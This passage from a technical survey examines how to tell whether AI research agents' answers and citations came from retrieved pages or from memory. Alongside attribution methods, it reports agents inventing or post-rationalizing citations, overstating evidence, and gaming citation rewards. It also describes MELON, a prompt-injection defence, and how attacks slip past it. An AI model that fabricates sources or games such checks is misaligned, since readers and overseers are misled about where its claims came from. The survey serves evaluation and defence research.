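Letting every later step vary, the most natural choice, can give credit to irrelevant steps. Mahale shows this with a simulated four-step process. A retrieval determines half of the outcome directly and the other half through a later tool call, which copies the retrieval's value 90% of the time. The other two steps have no effect on the outcome. When Mahale redrew the irrelevant first step and let the rest vary, the outcome fell by 0.50 from its value in the original run, the same drop as from redrawing the retrieval. The first step seemed important only because the retrieval after it had also changed.

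Placebo runs, which are new runs in which the step keeps its original value, correct this error. When the altered runs are compared with them, the useless step has an effect of zero and the retrieval has an effect of −0.45. Shah instead attributes the outcome to the latest step with a clearly nonzero effect. In Mahale's example, this rule attributes the outcome to the tool call that carried out the decision, not to the retrieval that led to it.

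Reusing the original random numbers in the later steps also gives useless steps an effect of exactly zero. But in about one run in ten, the retrieval's effect was also exactly zero, because its direct and indirect effects cancelled out. Something similar could happen to a browsing agent if a page supports a claim but also prompts a search that casts doubt on it. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that a page had no effect, so the actions along the way need to be compared too.

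Keeping the agent's later steps fixed after changing a page isolates the page's direct effect on the answer, but it can produce implausible runs. If the altered page names another governor, for example, the agent would be unlikely to search next for "Linda Lingle political party". Fixing the later steps is useful for testing whether the agent took a figure straight from a page, while letting the agent choose them again is better for testing whether the page affected the answer at all.

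### Scoring every passage

Context attribution scores each part of a context by its effect on a given output. It usually avoids new runs by keeping the agent's original text and calculating the probability the model assigns to that text in an altered context. This takes one pass through the model and no sampling, so even a change of 0.01 is measurable. The method needs the model's token probabilities with and without the retrieved text, and Abbas and colleagues note that closed frontier models do not expose these probabilities.

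The simplest version, leave-one-out, removes each source in turn:

scoreᵢ = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

Here R is the response or one statement in it, Q is the question, C is the context, and sᵢ is one source, such as a page or a sentence. A context with 98 sentences needs 98 passes, plus one for the original context.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, introduced a method that removes many sources at once. It describes each altered context by a mask v, a list with a 1 for every source it keeps and a 0 for every source it removes. Each source has an even chance of removal. For each mask, the method computes f(v), the probability of the original response, and converts it to log-odds:

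g(v) = log [f(v) / (1 − f(v))]

Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, while log-odds have no limits, which makes them easier to fit with a straight-line model. ContextCite then looks for a number b and weights w₁ to w_d that make this approximation as accurate as possible:

g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

The weights are the attribution scores. The fitting procedure, LASSO, penalizes large weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, and it lets the method work with fewer masks than sources. In one example, 32 masks were enough for 98 sentences.

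Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores by removing the highest-scoring sources and measuring how much less likely the response became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of new random masks. With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and methods based on attention, gradients and similarity of meaning. Averaging the model's attention to each source worked nearly as well on a Llama model but poorly on a Phi model.

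### Two pages with the same fact

Suppose an agent reads pages A and B, which both state the fact in its answer. Removing either page alone lowers the answer's probability by 0.01, but removing both lowers it by 0.60.

| Pages in the context | Probability of the answer | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| A only | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| B only | 0.94 | 2.75 |
| Neither | 0.35 | −0.62 |

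The two pages together account for most of the answer's probability. But leave-one-out deletes one page while the other is still there, so it measures a contribution of 0.01 for each and makes both look irrelevant.

Random masks do better, because half of the masks that remove A also remove B. If all four rows occur equally often and there is no penalty, ContextCite's straight-line fit gives each page a weight of 1.78, compared with 0.19 for leave-one-out on the same log-odds scale. The fit still overestimates the effect of removing one page, because a sum of separate effects can't represent two sources that substitute for each other. It predicts that the probability would fall from 0.98 to 0.88, about ten times the true drop.

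The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, averages each page's contribution over every order in which the pages could be added. Page A adds 0.59 if it comes first and 0.01 if it comes second, an average of 0.30. Page B gets the same, and the two shares add up to 0.60. Exact Shapley values are impractical for long contexts because the number of combinations doubles with each added source.

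Random masks also stop working when enough pages repeat the same fact. A mask removes all m copies with probability 1/2ᵐ, which is 1 in 1,024 for ten copies, so the chance that at least one of 32 masks removes all ten is about 3%. Ten news sites often carry the same agency story, so it is better to find all the pages that state the fact and remove them together. Deleting every supporting document from a search index does this for a whole benchmark.

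Redundancy also appears in experiments. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, gave Qwen3-32B multiple-choice questions with several relevant passages each. Keeping only the passage that ContextCite ranked highest preserved 57% of the accuracy gained from the full context. Removing just that passage lost only 7% of the gain.

### Memory as a source that stays in place

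If page B in the example were the model's memory, the agent would still give the answer with probability 0.95 with page A and 0.94 without it. But an experimenter couldn't produce the "A only" and "Neither" rows of the table, because deleting text doesn't delete the model's memory. Every ContextCite mask leaves memory in place too. A score near zero may therefore mean that the page had no influence, or that the agent could answer from memory when the page was removed.

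Trinh and colleagues tested this by training models further on some of the passages that later appeared in their contexts. For the three attribution methods that use the probability of the response, including ContextCite, scores tended to fall after the training. They then used the scores to classify passages as inside or outside the training material. All four methods did about as well as guessing, with the best right 52% of the time. Yet ContextCite's scores had predicted the effects of new masks very well on a standard question set, with a rank correlation of 0.97 for a Llama model. A method can therefore predict the effects of deletions accurately but fail to distinguish retrieved content from internal knowledge.

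The classification test was probably too hard to show much, though. It used only questions that the trained model could answer without context, so removing a passage should have had little effect. Its labels also record whether a passage was in the training material, not whether the model used it in a given answer.

Abbas and colleagues found that, of the claims they examined, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model could produce 220 without any passages. When given passages containing a false value, the model switched to that value in 191 of these cases (87%). A test that only removed the passages would have suggested that they hardly mattered for these claims, even though editing them changed most of the answers.

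Abbas and colleagues also measured how well deletion scores predicted which claims would survive the edit. They used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random surviving claim as more memory-based than a random changed one, so 0.5 is chance. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model tested. The average rose to 0.79 when they compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the disputed value alone. They conclude that even this signal measures the knowledge stored in the model more than the information it used.

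They attribute a claim to the page if it changed when the page did. As in other knowledge-conflict experiments, though, the model may have recalled an answer and then deferred to the page. The low scores therefore show that deleting content and contradicting it give different attributions, but not which method identifies the source when the model's memory and the page agree.

### Lower costs and longer runs

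ContextCite has to start again with new masks for every statement. AT2, which Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe, does most of this work in advance. A transformer has many attention heads, components that determine how strongly each new token draws on earlier ones. Some heads are much more informative than others. When a model listed the distances of three field goals, one head attended to those numbers in the article while two others attended to unrelated text. AT2 uses random masks on a set of training examples to learn a coefficient θ for each head. The score of a new source is then

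scoreᵢ = Σ θₕ × (attention of head h to source i)

where the sum runs over all heads. The model computes its attention anyway when it writes, so a new score needs no further masks. AT2 was about as accurate as methods that use many masks and several times more efficient, but it requires access to the model's internals.

For long contexts, *TracLLM* (2025) speeds up existing scoring methods by searching for the influential text. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) estimates all leave-one-out scores to within an error ε. The number of model calls it needs grows as √log(1/ε)/ε and does not grow with the number of sources. Its tests used a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The guarantee covers only the accuracy of the leave-one-out scores, and even exact scores would be only 0.01 for each of the two pages above.

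Agents add another difficulty because any of dozens of actions may need explaining. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) divides a trajectory into parts, each containing one tool result, thought or tool call, so that it can score the model's own reasoning as well as the retrieved pages. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that repeated alterations take more computation as the run gets longer and as more actions are examined.

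Meng and colleagues reduce the cost of full replays by predicting most results and checking a random sample. Their aim was to train agents, and they replayed alternative actions, but the same calculation would work for altered pages. If d is the predicted effect, D the effect measured in a replay and q the probability of running that replay, the estimate is

d + (S/q)(D − d)

where S is 1 if the replay took place and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prediction is 0.1, the true effect is 0.5 and one decision in four gets a replay. The estimate is 0.1 three times out of four and 1.7 once, which averages 0.5. A single estimate can be absurd, so the method suits an overseer who wants an agent's average reliance on its pages better than one who wants to explain a particular claim. In a simulation with known effects, it cut the typical error from 0.116 to 0.067.

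### Masking the user's request

Most replays keep the user's request and change the page. Zhu, Yang and colleagues did the opposite to detect prompt injection. Their method, which Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, call masked re-execution, keeps everything the tools have returned but replaces the request with a neutral task, such as summarising the content. If the agent makes the same tool call anyway, the call probably came from the page:

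P(a | request, pages) ≈ P(a | pages)

If the call disappears when the request is masked, it depended on the request. The comparison covers only tool calls, because the surrounding text often differs between runs. It also includes calls from earlier masked runs, because an agent without a task may act on a page's instructions sooner.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, MELON reduced the average success rate of attacks on GPT-4o from 16.06% to 0.24%, but roughly doubled the number of model calls. It also raised false alarms on nine of 97 harmless tasks. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source. The user's request and the outside source both led to the tool call in these cases, so the call can't be correctly attributed to just one of them.

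The test also misses other influences. Zhu and colleagues examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 73% of them, the page affected what the agent wrote but not which tools it called. In another 15%, the original run reused information it already had, while the masked run made a new call to fetch it, so the calls didn't match.

The neutral task also tells the model to carry out any instructions it finds. A matching call therefore shows that the page can prompt the call when the model has been told to follow such instructions. The page might not have prompted the same call under the user's own request.

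For ordinary browsing, masking only the user's request is not enough to show where an action came from. If the request were masked, the agent would no longer search for "Linda Lingle political party", so MELON would attribute that query to the user, even though a retrieved page supplied the name. Masking the page as well would reveal its contribution, unless the model already knew that Lingle was Hawaii's sixth governor.

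## Checking whether citations support claims and whether the agent used them

A replay can show whether an agent relied on a page, but it takes many runs. A citation is already in the answer, and an overseer can check four things about it, in order of increasing difficulty: whether the address exists, whether the agent read the page, whether the page supports the claim, and whether the page influenced the claim.

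### Dead links and unopened pages

A program can test a cited web address by requesting the page and, if nothing comes back, looking for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls a dead address stale if the archive has a copy and hallucinated if it doesn't. Across ten commercial systems, 5–18% of the cited addresses were dead, and 3–13% were hallucinated. The hallucination rate was 13.3% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent and 3.5% for OpenAI's deep research agent.

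These rates are approximate because a real page that the archive never saved counts as hallucinated, and some live sites block requests from programs. When Rao and colleagues used a real browser to open 600 addresses that their software couldn't classify, 89% were live or merely blocked.

If a cited web address never existed, the model almost certainly invented or miscopied it. An address that used to work is harder to interpret. Rao and colleagues see it as a sign that the system retrieved the page from an outdated index, but the model could also have remembered the address.

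Comparing the citation with the agent's log is more reliable. *Wayfinder* (2026), a method that uses an agent's past citations to decide where the agent should search, keeps a citation only if the cited document appears in a tool's output. This filter removes invented addresses and real ones that the agent remembered but never retrieved.

Rao and colleagues also gave models a tool to check their own links. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This helps readers, but it makes a working link weaker evidence of where a claim came from, because an agent can keep its claim and replace a dead link with a live one it found afterward.

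A working link can also lead to the wrong page. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) found that only 0.7% of 4,863 citations by biomedical research agents failed to lead to a real paper, but 15.9% of the working ones led to a paper that didn't support the claim. One agent gave a roughly correct figure for a vaccine's efficacy and named the right trial, but its link led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. PubMed, the main index of medical papers, numbers its records almost consecutively, so an invented number will usually lead to some real paper. This may partly explain why so few citations failed.

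An agent may also cite a page it never opened. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined 65 reports from each of two models with web search. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 95 of the 496 pages it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). Luna worked almost entirely from search snippets, which had a median length of 585 characters.

An agent can get a claim from a page it never opened if the search snippet contained the claim. But if the agent saw only the snippet and the supporting sentence is elsewhere on the page, the page supports the claim but can't have been the agent's source. An auditor who downloads the full page would miss this, so the auditor has to compare the claim with the exact text the agent received.

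A missing citation doesn't show that a claim came from memory. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied four commercial chatbots, partly through conversations donated by 613 users, and found that some claims in the chatbots' responses rested on uncited search results.

### Measuring support

Auditors usually measure support with two scores:

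citation precision = citations that support their statement / all citations

citation recall = statements that their citations support / statements that need a citation

Suppose a report contains ten statements that need a source, and eight of them have one citation each. If six of those citations support their statements, precision is 6/8 = 75% and recall is 6/10 = 60%. An agent could raise its recall by citing every retrieved page after every sentence, but its precision would fall.

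Trivial citations can inflate precision. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asked how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer cited sources for the title and for the fact that the book is a novel, but not for the length of the coma, "three months".

Long reports contain too many citations to check by hand, so researchers use models as judges. *Towards Fine-Grained Citation Evaluation in Generated Text* (Zhang, Aliannejadi and colleagues, 2024) compared several automated judges with human labels on 12,681 statement-citation pairs. The best overall was an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. Its AUROC was 0.93 for distinguishing full support from none, 0.82 for full from partial support, and 0.74 for partial support from none. In one case of partial support, the source confirmed that Macquarie Island is the most humid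 place in Australia but not the statement's description of its location.

The language model in that comparison, GPT-3.5, did little better than chance. Researchers now use much stronger models, but the choice of judge still matters. When Jeong used a judge from a different model family, the share of working citations judged to lead to the wrong paper fell from 15.9% to 10.6%. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tests judges on claims altered in 19 ways, some of which leave the claims only partly supported, such as changing one key detail or mixing true and false elements. A judge that can only answer yes or no must count such claims as either supported or unsupported, so two audits can give the same report quite different scores.

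### What the audits found

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested the citations that 14 models gave when answering research questions. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and 81–96% of the cited pages were on topic, but only 39–77% of the citations supported the facts in the claim. An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), found citation accuracy of 40–80% across deep research systems.

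Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make. The table gives the share of citations that supported the facts.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 (%) | Claude Opus 4.6 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

The researchers' explanation is that too much information makes it harder for the models to combine facts accurately. The scoring may also have contributed. The software applied a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it in that passage. If more searching leads a model to write longer passages, each citation has to support more sentences, and more of those sentences will be marked unsupported.

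A failed support check doesn't show whether the claim came from memory, another page, or a misreading of the cited page.

A claim can also have supporting citations and still overstate the evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues call a conclusion smoothed if some of the cited evidence supports it but the evidence as a whole is weaker or narrower than the conclusion. One model searched all the cited documents for support, another looked for qualifications and counterevidence, and a judge then scored the claim from 1 to 5. The researchers regard a score of 3 or more as materially misleading. On one benchmark, 29% of Luna's conclusions and 93% of those from Gemini Deep Research scored that high. These shares may be too high, since one of the human annotators gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims the judge had flagged.

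Singha Roy and colleagues then gave Luna and Sonnet 5 the full text of the cited pages and had them rewrite their reports. When the models were also told to match each claim to the strength of the evidence, the share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Providing only the pages or only the instruction helped much less. This suggests that many of the overstatements arose because the agent hadn't read the page and hadn't been told to be careful.

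### Finding the sub-agent that made the error

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. A searcher condenses the pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator writes the final report. Any of them can garble a claim or lose its citation.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) finds the source of an error by comparing each agent's output with its own inputs. A language model extracts every passage in the inputs that supports a sentence in the output. It then removes the passages without citations and checks whether the rest still support the sentence. Finally, it checks whether the sentence has the citations it needs. Each of the four possible errors also gives a clue to where the content came from.

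| Error | What went wrong | Likely origin of the content |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The inputs don't fully support the sentence | The agent's memory, an inference or an invention |
| Uncited input reliance | The sentence needs support from input that had no citation | Another agent's output, with the original source unknown |
| Uncited output | The input had citations, but the sentence has none | A source that the record can identify |
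| Insufficient citations | The sentence lacks some of the citations it needs | Several sources, not all of them listed |

To find which agent introduced an error in the final report, the method starts with the orchestrator and works backwards. Suppose the report says that Lingle served for eight years and cites an article that doesn't mention this. If a researcher's note made the same claim and cited the same article, the orchestrator passed the claim on correctly, and the method moves to the researcher. If nothing the researcher received mentions eight years, the researcher introduced the error.

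Hirsch and colleagues tested three open-source systems. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the orchestrator, and about 30% of those were hallucinations. In MS-Agent, 52.6% came from the orchestrator and the rest from an agent that writes individual chapters. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, the orchestrator introduced all the errors, and 95% of them were hallucinations.

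AI-Q's orchestrator got most of the blame, even though it made mistakes in 30.9% of its sampled sentences and the researcher made them in 70.8%. One reason may be that the orchestrator left out many of the researcher's bad sentences. The method also makes this result more likely, because it stops at the first faulty agent it reaches. If the researcher invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped the figure's citation, the method attributes the error only to the orchestrator.

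The method's labels are also imperfect, and agreed with human annotators' labels on 76% of 50 sentences. Because the method matches texts and does not test causes, it labels both a true fact that the orchestrator remembered and an invented statistic as hallucinations.

The diagnosis led to two repairs for AI-Q. Replacing the researcher's notes with the original snippets raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%. An instruction not to use uncited information raised recall to 69.6% and precision to 91.0%. The recall figures have standard errors of three to four points, so the recall gains are less certain than the researchers suggest.

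### When a citation is faithful

Suppose the agent retrieved a page and the page supports the claim. The remaining question is whether the page influenced the claim. Wallat and colleagues define a citation of page a for statement s as faithful if

1. a is one of the pages the model retrieved;
2. a supports s; and
3. a had a causal effect on s.

A post-rationalized citation fails the third condition. A model that has learned that Berlin is Germany's capital may answer from memory and then cite a page containing that fact, which makes the citation correct but unfaithful. If the model chooses a page only by matching words, it may instead cite one containing "Berlin has the best night-life", which doesn't support the answer.

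Some systems write an answer and then search for sources to attach. Wallat and colleagues call these citations unfaithful by design. A system that writes its citations together with the answer might cite faithfully, but it isn't guaranteed to.

The definition has two testable consequences. Changing the relevant information on a cited page should lead the model to change its statement or to reach the same statement another way, such as from memory. Adding irrelevant text to the context shouldn't change the citation if the answer stays the same.

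Overdetermination makes the effect of changing a page hard to interpret, so Wallat and colleagues tested the effect of adding irrelevant text.

### The planting test

The planting test takes three steps.

1. Have the model answer a question from a set of passages, with citations.
2. Copy a few words from the answer into a passage that the model didn't cite for them.
3. Run the model again and see whether it now cites that passage for the same statement.

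Adding a short phrase such as "Emperor penguin" to the passage gives it no new evidence. Wallat and colleagues reason that if a model starts citing the passage after this change, it is selecting citations by matching words.

The test used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere had trained to answer from sources. The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

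Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful, but the percentages include only cases in which the original statement reappeared in the new answer. The 12% is 116 of 936 such cases, and it would be 9% over all 1,344 random-passage cases. Command R+ can also attach several citations to one phrase, so it may have added a citation to the altered passage while still citing the original source.

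### Subtracting a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so citing the altered passage meant dropping the original source. In one case, the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. On a second run, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still among the sources.

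They also added a control, in which the model sees the same passages without the planted words. The effect of planting is then

effect = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

On Natural Questions, the model cited a relevant, previously uncited passage for 52 of 371 claims after the planting and for none of the 371 in the control, an effect of 14.0 percentage points. The table gives the results for each way of choosing the passage.

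| Passage that received the words | Cited after planting | Cited in the control | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant, not cited before | 52 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +14.0 |
| Taken from another question | 40 of 371 | 0 of 371 | +10.8 |
| Already cited for another sentence, counting any citation | 58 of 69 | 69 of 69 | −15.9 |
| Already cited for another sentence, counting only citations of the planted claim | 9 of 69 | 0 of 69 | +13.0 |

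The control rate for the relevant, uncited passages had to be essentially zero. Khan and Bhuyan had picked these passages because the model's original answer didn't cite them for the claim. Removing the planted words restored the original context, and the model always chose the most probable next token, so it produced the same answer again.

The raw rate is badly misleading when the model had already cited the passage for another sentence. The researchers selected passages that the model had already cited before the planting, so the control rate was 100%. After the planting, the model cited them 79% to 90% of the time across four question sets, so planting made citation less likely. The high raw rates came from this selection and don't show widespread post-rationalization. Planting raised the rate of citations attached to the planted claim itself by 11 to 20 points, although three of the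 four sets had too few questions for a reliable estimate.

This error may not affect the 55% that Wallat and colleagues found for such passages, because they say they counted only citations of the planted statement. However, they did not run a control.

The effect for relevant, uncited passages also varied by question set. It was 14.8 points on HAGRID and 9.1 on QAMPARI, which both use Wikipedia, but 2.9 on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages and has longer answers. Khan and Bhuyan summarize the Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven, which fits two of the three sets.

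A control matters even more for commercial agents, whose output varies between runs. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, saved a GPT-5.4 agent's searches and had it write its final answers again. Even though they changed nothing between the two runs, 15% of its decisions on whether to cite a given page differed. A planting test on such an agent could count some of these random changes as post-rationalization.

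### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model could be following instructions rather than post-rationalizing when it cites the altered passage, since the passage does contain the words and the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages.

The objection is stronger for some plantings than others. "Heath Ledger plays the" names the actor, and the surrounding text is about the Joker, so a reader might accept the passage as weak support. A planted phrase that only repeats words from the question would support nothing. Khan and Bhuyan chose the four consecutive words with the most characters, which will only sometimes include the answer. They could compare the plantings that include it with those that don't, but they haven't yet checked any of the moved citations by hand.

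Obedience explains why the model might consider the altered passage, but not why it would prefer that passage to one that states the whole claim. The planted words always came at the end of a passage, and their position may have contributed to the preference. Selvam and Ghosh found that formatting also affects citations. Rewriting a page with headings and lists instead of plain paragraphs raised its citations by 0.5 per answer, although both versions contained the same facts.

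A more basic difficulty is that planting text changes the run it is supposed to explain. In the second run, Ledger's name in the plot summary may have influenced the answer. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer, and that checking this assumption would require examining the model's internal states.

Even if the planted words had no such influence, a moved citation wouldn't show that the answer came from memory. The model could have taken the answer from the Ledger article both times and cited the wrong passage the second time. In that case, only the new citation would be unfaithful.

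The planting test also misses careful post-rationalization. A model could recall each answer from memory, then cite the passage that best supports it and ignore stray phrases. It would score zero on the test even though none of its citations influenced its answers. The test is therefore better evidence of how a model chooses citations than of where its claims come from.

### Agents trained to answer correctly

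Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. Each agent's developers had trained it from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. The table gives the planting effect, in percentage points, for relevant, uncited passages.

| Question set | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 14.7 |
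| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 13.4 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

No agent showed a detectable improvement. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse than the original model on RAGTruth. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so it could easily have missed a small improvement.

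The result makes sense because the agents' rewards didn't depend on which passage they cited, so an agent that found the right answer but cited the wrong page was not penalized.

But Khan and Bhuyan didn't test the agents on the task they had learned. They switched off searching and gave every model the same five passages, which kept the evidence equal but meant the agents couldn't choose what to look for. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. An agent that finds its own pages might cite them differently.

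The agents had also been trained on different data from the original model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. All four models have 7 billion parameters and were tested with a single prompt. The high rates for Command R+ suggest that the problem isn't limited to small models, but no comparable test covers the much stronger models behind current browsing agents.

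### Rewarding faithful citation

If rewards for correct answers don't improve citations, developers can reward citations directly. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) rewards search agents for grounding facts in cited sources and connecting the evidence, because agents rewarded only for correct answers can earn rewards through shortcuts and hallucinations. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) uses a language model to score an agent's citations and penalizes irrelevant ones, so that the agent can't gain by citing every document it retrieves.

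These rewards encourage an agent to cite sources that support its claims, whether or not those sources influenced its answer. An agent that already knows an answer can earn them by finding a suitable page afterwards. *ATTRICITE* (2026) comes close to training that skill directly. It gives a 4-billion-parameter model a passage from a published paper and rewards it for finding the source the human author cited there. This is useful for repairing references, but the model learns to find a source for a claim someone has already written.

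*SelfCite* (2025) instead rewards citations that influence the model's statement. It removes the cited text from the context and measures how much the probability of the statement changes. An 8-billion-parameter model can learn from this signal without human labels or an outside judge. But like other deletion tests, it can miss a page's influence when the model's memory or another page could supply the same statement.

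Khan and Bhuyan propose using the planting test during training. After each answer, the software would plant a phrase in an uncited passage, run the model again, and penalise it if the citation moved. This method needs no judge, but nobody has tried it yet. A model could learn to avoid the penalty by ignoring short phrases at the end of passages, without relying more on the pages it cites. A similar problem arose in VERITAS when training rewarded agents for appearing to use their search results.

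Wallat and colleagues suggest that a faithful model answering from memory should either cite itself or leave out the citation. Rewarding citation support encourages the opposite, because an agent scores higher if it finds a page for every claim, including those it already knew.

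## Looking for the source inside the model

When a model knows that Harry Morgan played Colonel Potter and a tool returns the same name, the answer doesn't show whether the model recalled the name or copied it. Recalling and copying could still look different inside the model. Anyone who has the model's weights can record its internal activity as it writes, or alter that activity and see whether the answer changes.

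### How a model arrives at its next word

A transformer represents each token it reads as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately. Both add their output to the vector. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. A higher logit makes a token more probable.

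Text from a retrieved page can reach the answer only through attention heads, because feed-forward blocks process each token separately. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) summarises earlier research on the less direct route that facts from training take. When the model reads a name such as "Poland", feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers add facts about Poland to the vector for that word. Attention heads at the end of the text then pick out the fact needed to answer the question.

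Models use attention both to recall facts from memory and to copy them from a page, so heavy attention to a page is weak evidence that the answer came from it. If a page mentions Poland but not its capital, a head could attend to the word "Poland" on the page and pick up "Warsaw", which the feed-forward blocks had added there from memory.

### Activation patching

Activation patching measures how much one component contributes to an answer. It takes three steps.

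1. Run the model on two prompts that lead to different answers, and save the internal activations from the first, called the clean run.
2. Run the second prompt again, called the corrupted run, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how far the answer moves towards that of the clean run.

The result is usually a fraction of the total difference between the two runs:

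effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Each term measures the model's preference between the two answers, usually as the difference between their logits. Suppose the clean prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, the corrupted prompt states that it is Warsaw, and both then ask for the capital. London's logit exceeds Warsaw's by 4 in the clean run and falls short of it by 6 in the corrupted run. Patching one attention head changes the corrupted run's difference from −6 to −1. The head's effect is

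(−1 − (−6)) / (4 − (−6)) = 5/10 = 0.5

An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means it fully restored the clean run's preference. The effect can also be below 0 or above 1, and the effects of separate components need not add up to 1.

These two prompts differ only in what the statement says, so patching between them traces the statement's contribution. It doesn't trace the contribution of the model's memory of Poland's capital, which is the same in both runs. Patching can trace memory if the prompts differ in the country instead. If both prompts say that the capital is London, but one asks about Poland and the other about France, the stated answer stays the same while the remembered one changes from Warsaw to Paris.

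When memory and the page agree, patching has the same overdetermination problem as deletion. Suppose Warsaw's lead over London is 5.0 with a correct page and 4.8 without one. The patching effect is divided by the difference, which is only 0.2, so an irrelevant disturbance of 0.1 looks like an effect of 0.5. A possible solution is to find the components that carry the page's answer when the page and memory conflict, then check whether they are active when the two agree. This works only if the components have the same function in both cases.

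### Heads that favour the page or memory

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), Yu, Merullo and Pavlick looked for such components using false statements about capitals like the one above. They found individual attention heads that promoted the answer in the context and others that promoted the memorised one. They could change how often the model gave each answer by strengthening or weakening a head's output.

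The heads' roles proved less fixed than this suggested. In 2025, Li and colleagues introduced ParaConflict, a larger set of conflicts covering several kinds of fact. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, that study found that "context heads" and "memory heads" could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, and that intervening on several heads at once didn't always produce the sum of their separate effects. A head that carries memory in a one-sentence test may carry the page's answer in an agent's long context, so an overseer can't choose a few heads once and rely on them to identify the source from then on.

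Fouilhé and colleagues found that larger models, which also knew more of the facts, gave the memorised answer more often. The rank correlation between model size and use of memory was 0.53.

On average, post-training lowered the share of memorised answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 models and by 5.0 points in the Ministral models trained for reasoning, but raised it by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral models. Measurements made on a base model may therefore be a poor guide to the agent a developer builds from it.

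They also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion step to the vectors in earlier layers to show which answer the model would favour if processing stopped there. In every model family, the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the layers. Earlier layers may already hold the information that decides between them, but in a form the conversion step can't decode.

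### Reading a contradiction can suppress recall

A page could override memory by outscoring a fact the model has recalled, or by preventing the model from fully recalling it. Paraselli and colleagues found evidence that recall is prevented. They tested models that accept both text and images, using about 38,000 false statements about celebrities, buildings and artworks. The false statements were always text, but the question either named the subject or showed a picture of it. They kept only cases where the model could identify the subject and answer correctly without the false statement.

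Most of the models relied more on memory when the subject was shown in a picture than when it was named. When asked which country a building was in, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model gave the remembered country in 2.2% of cases if the question named the building and 83.0% if it showed a picture. The gap was much smaller for some models and questions, and there was almost no gap for a larger Gemma model.

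To find the cause, the researchers switched off the feed-forward blocks at the subject's position, five layers at a time. They measured the change in

M = log P(remembered answer) − log P(answer in the context)

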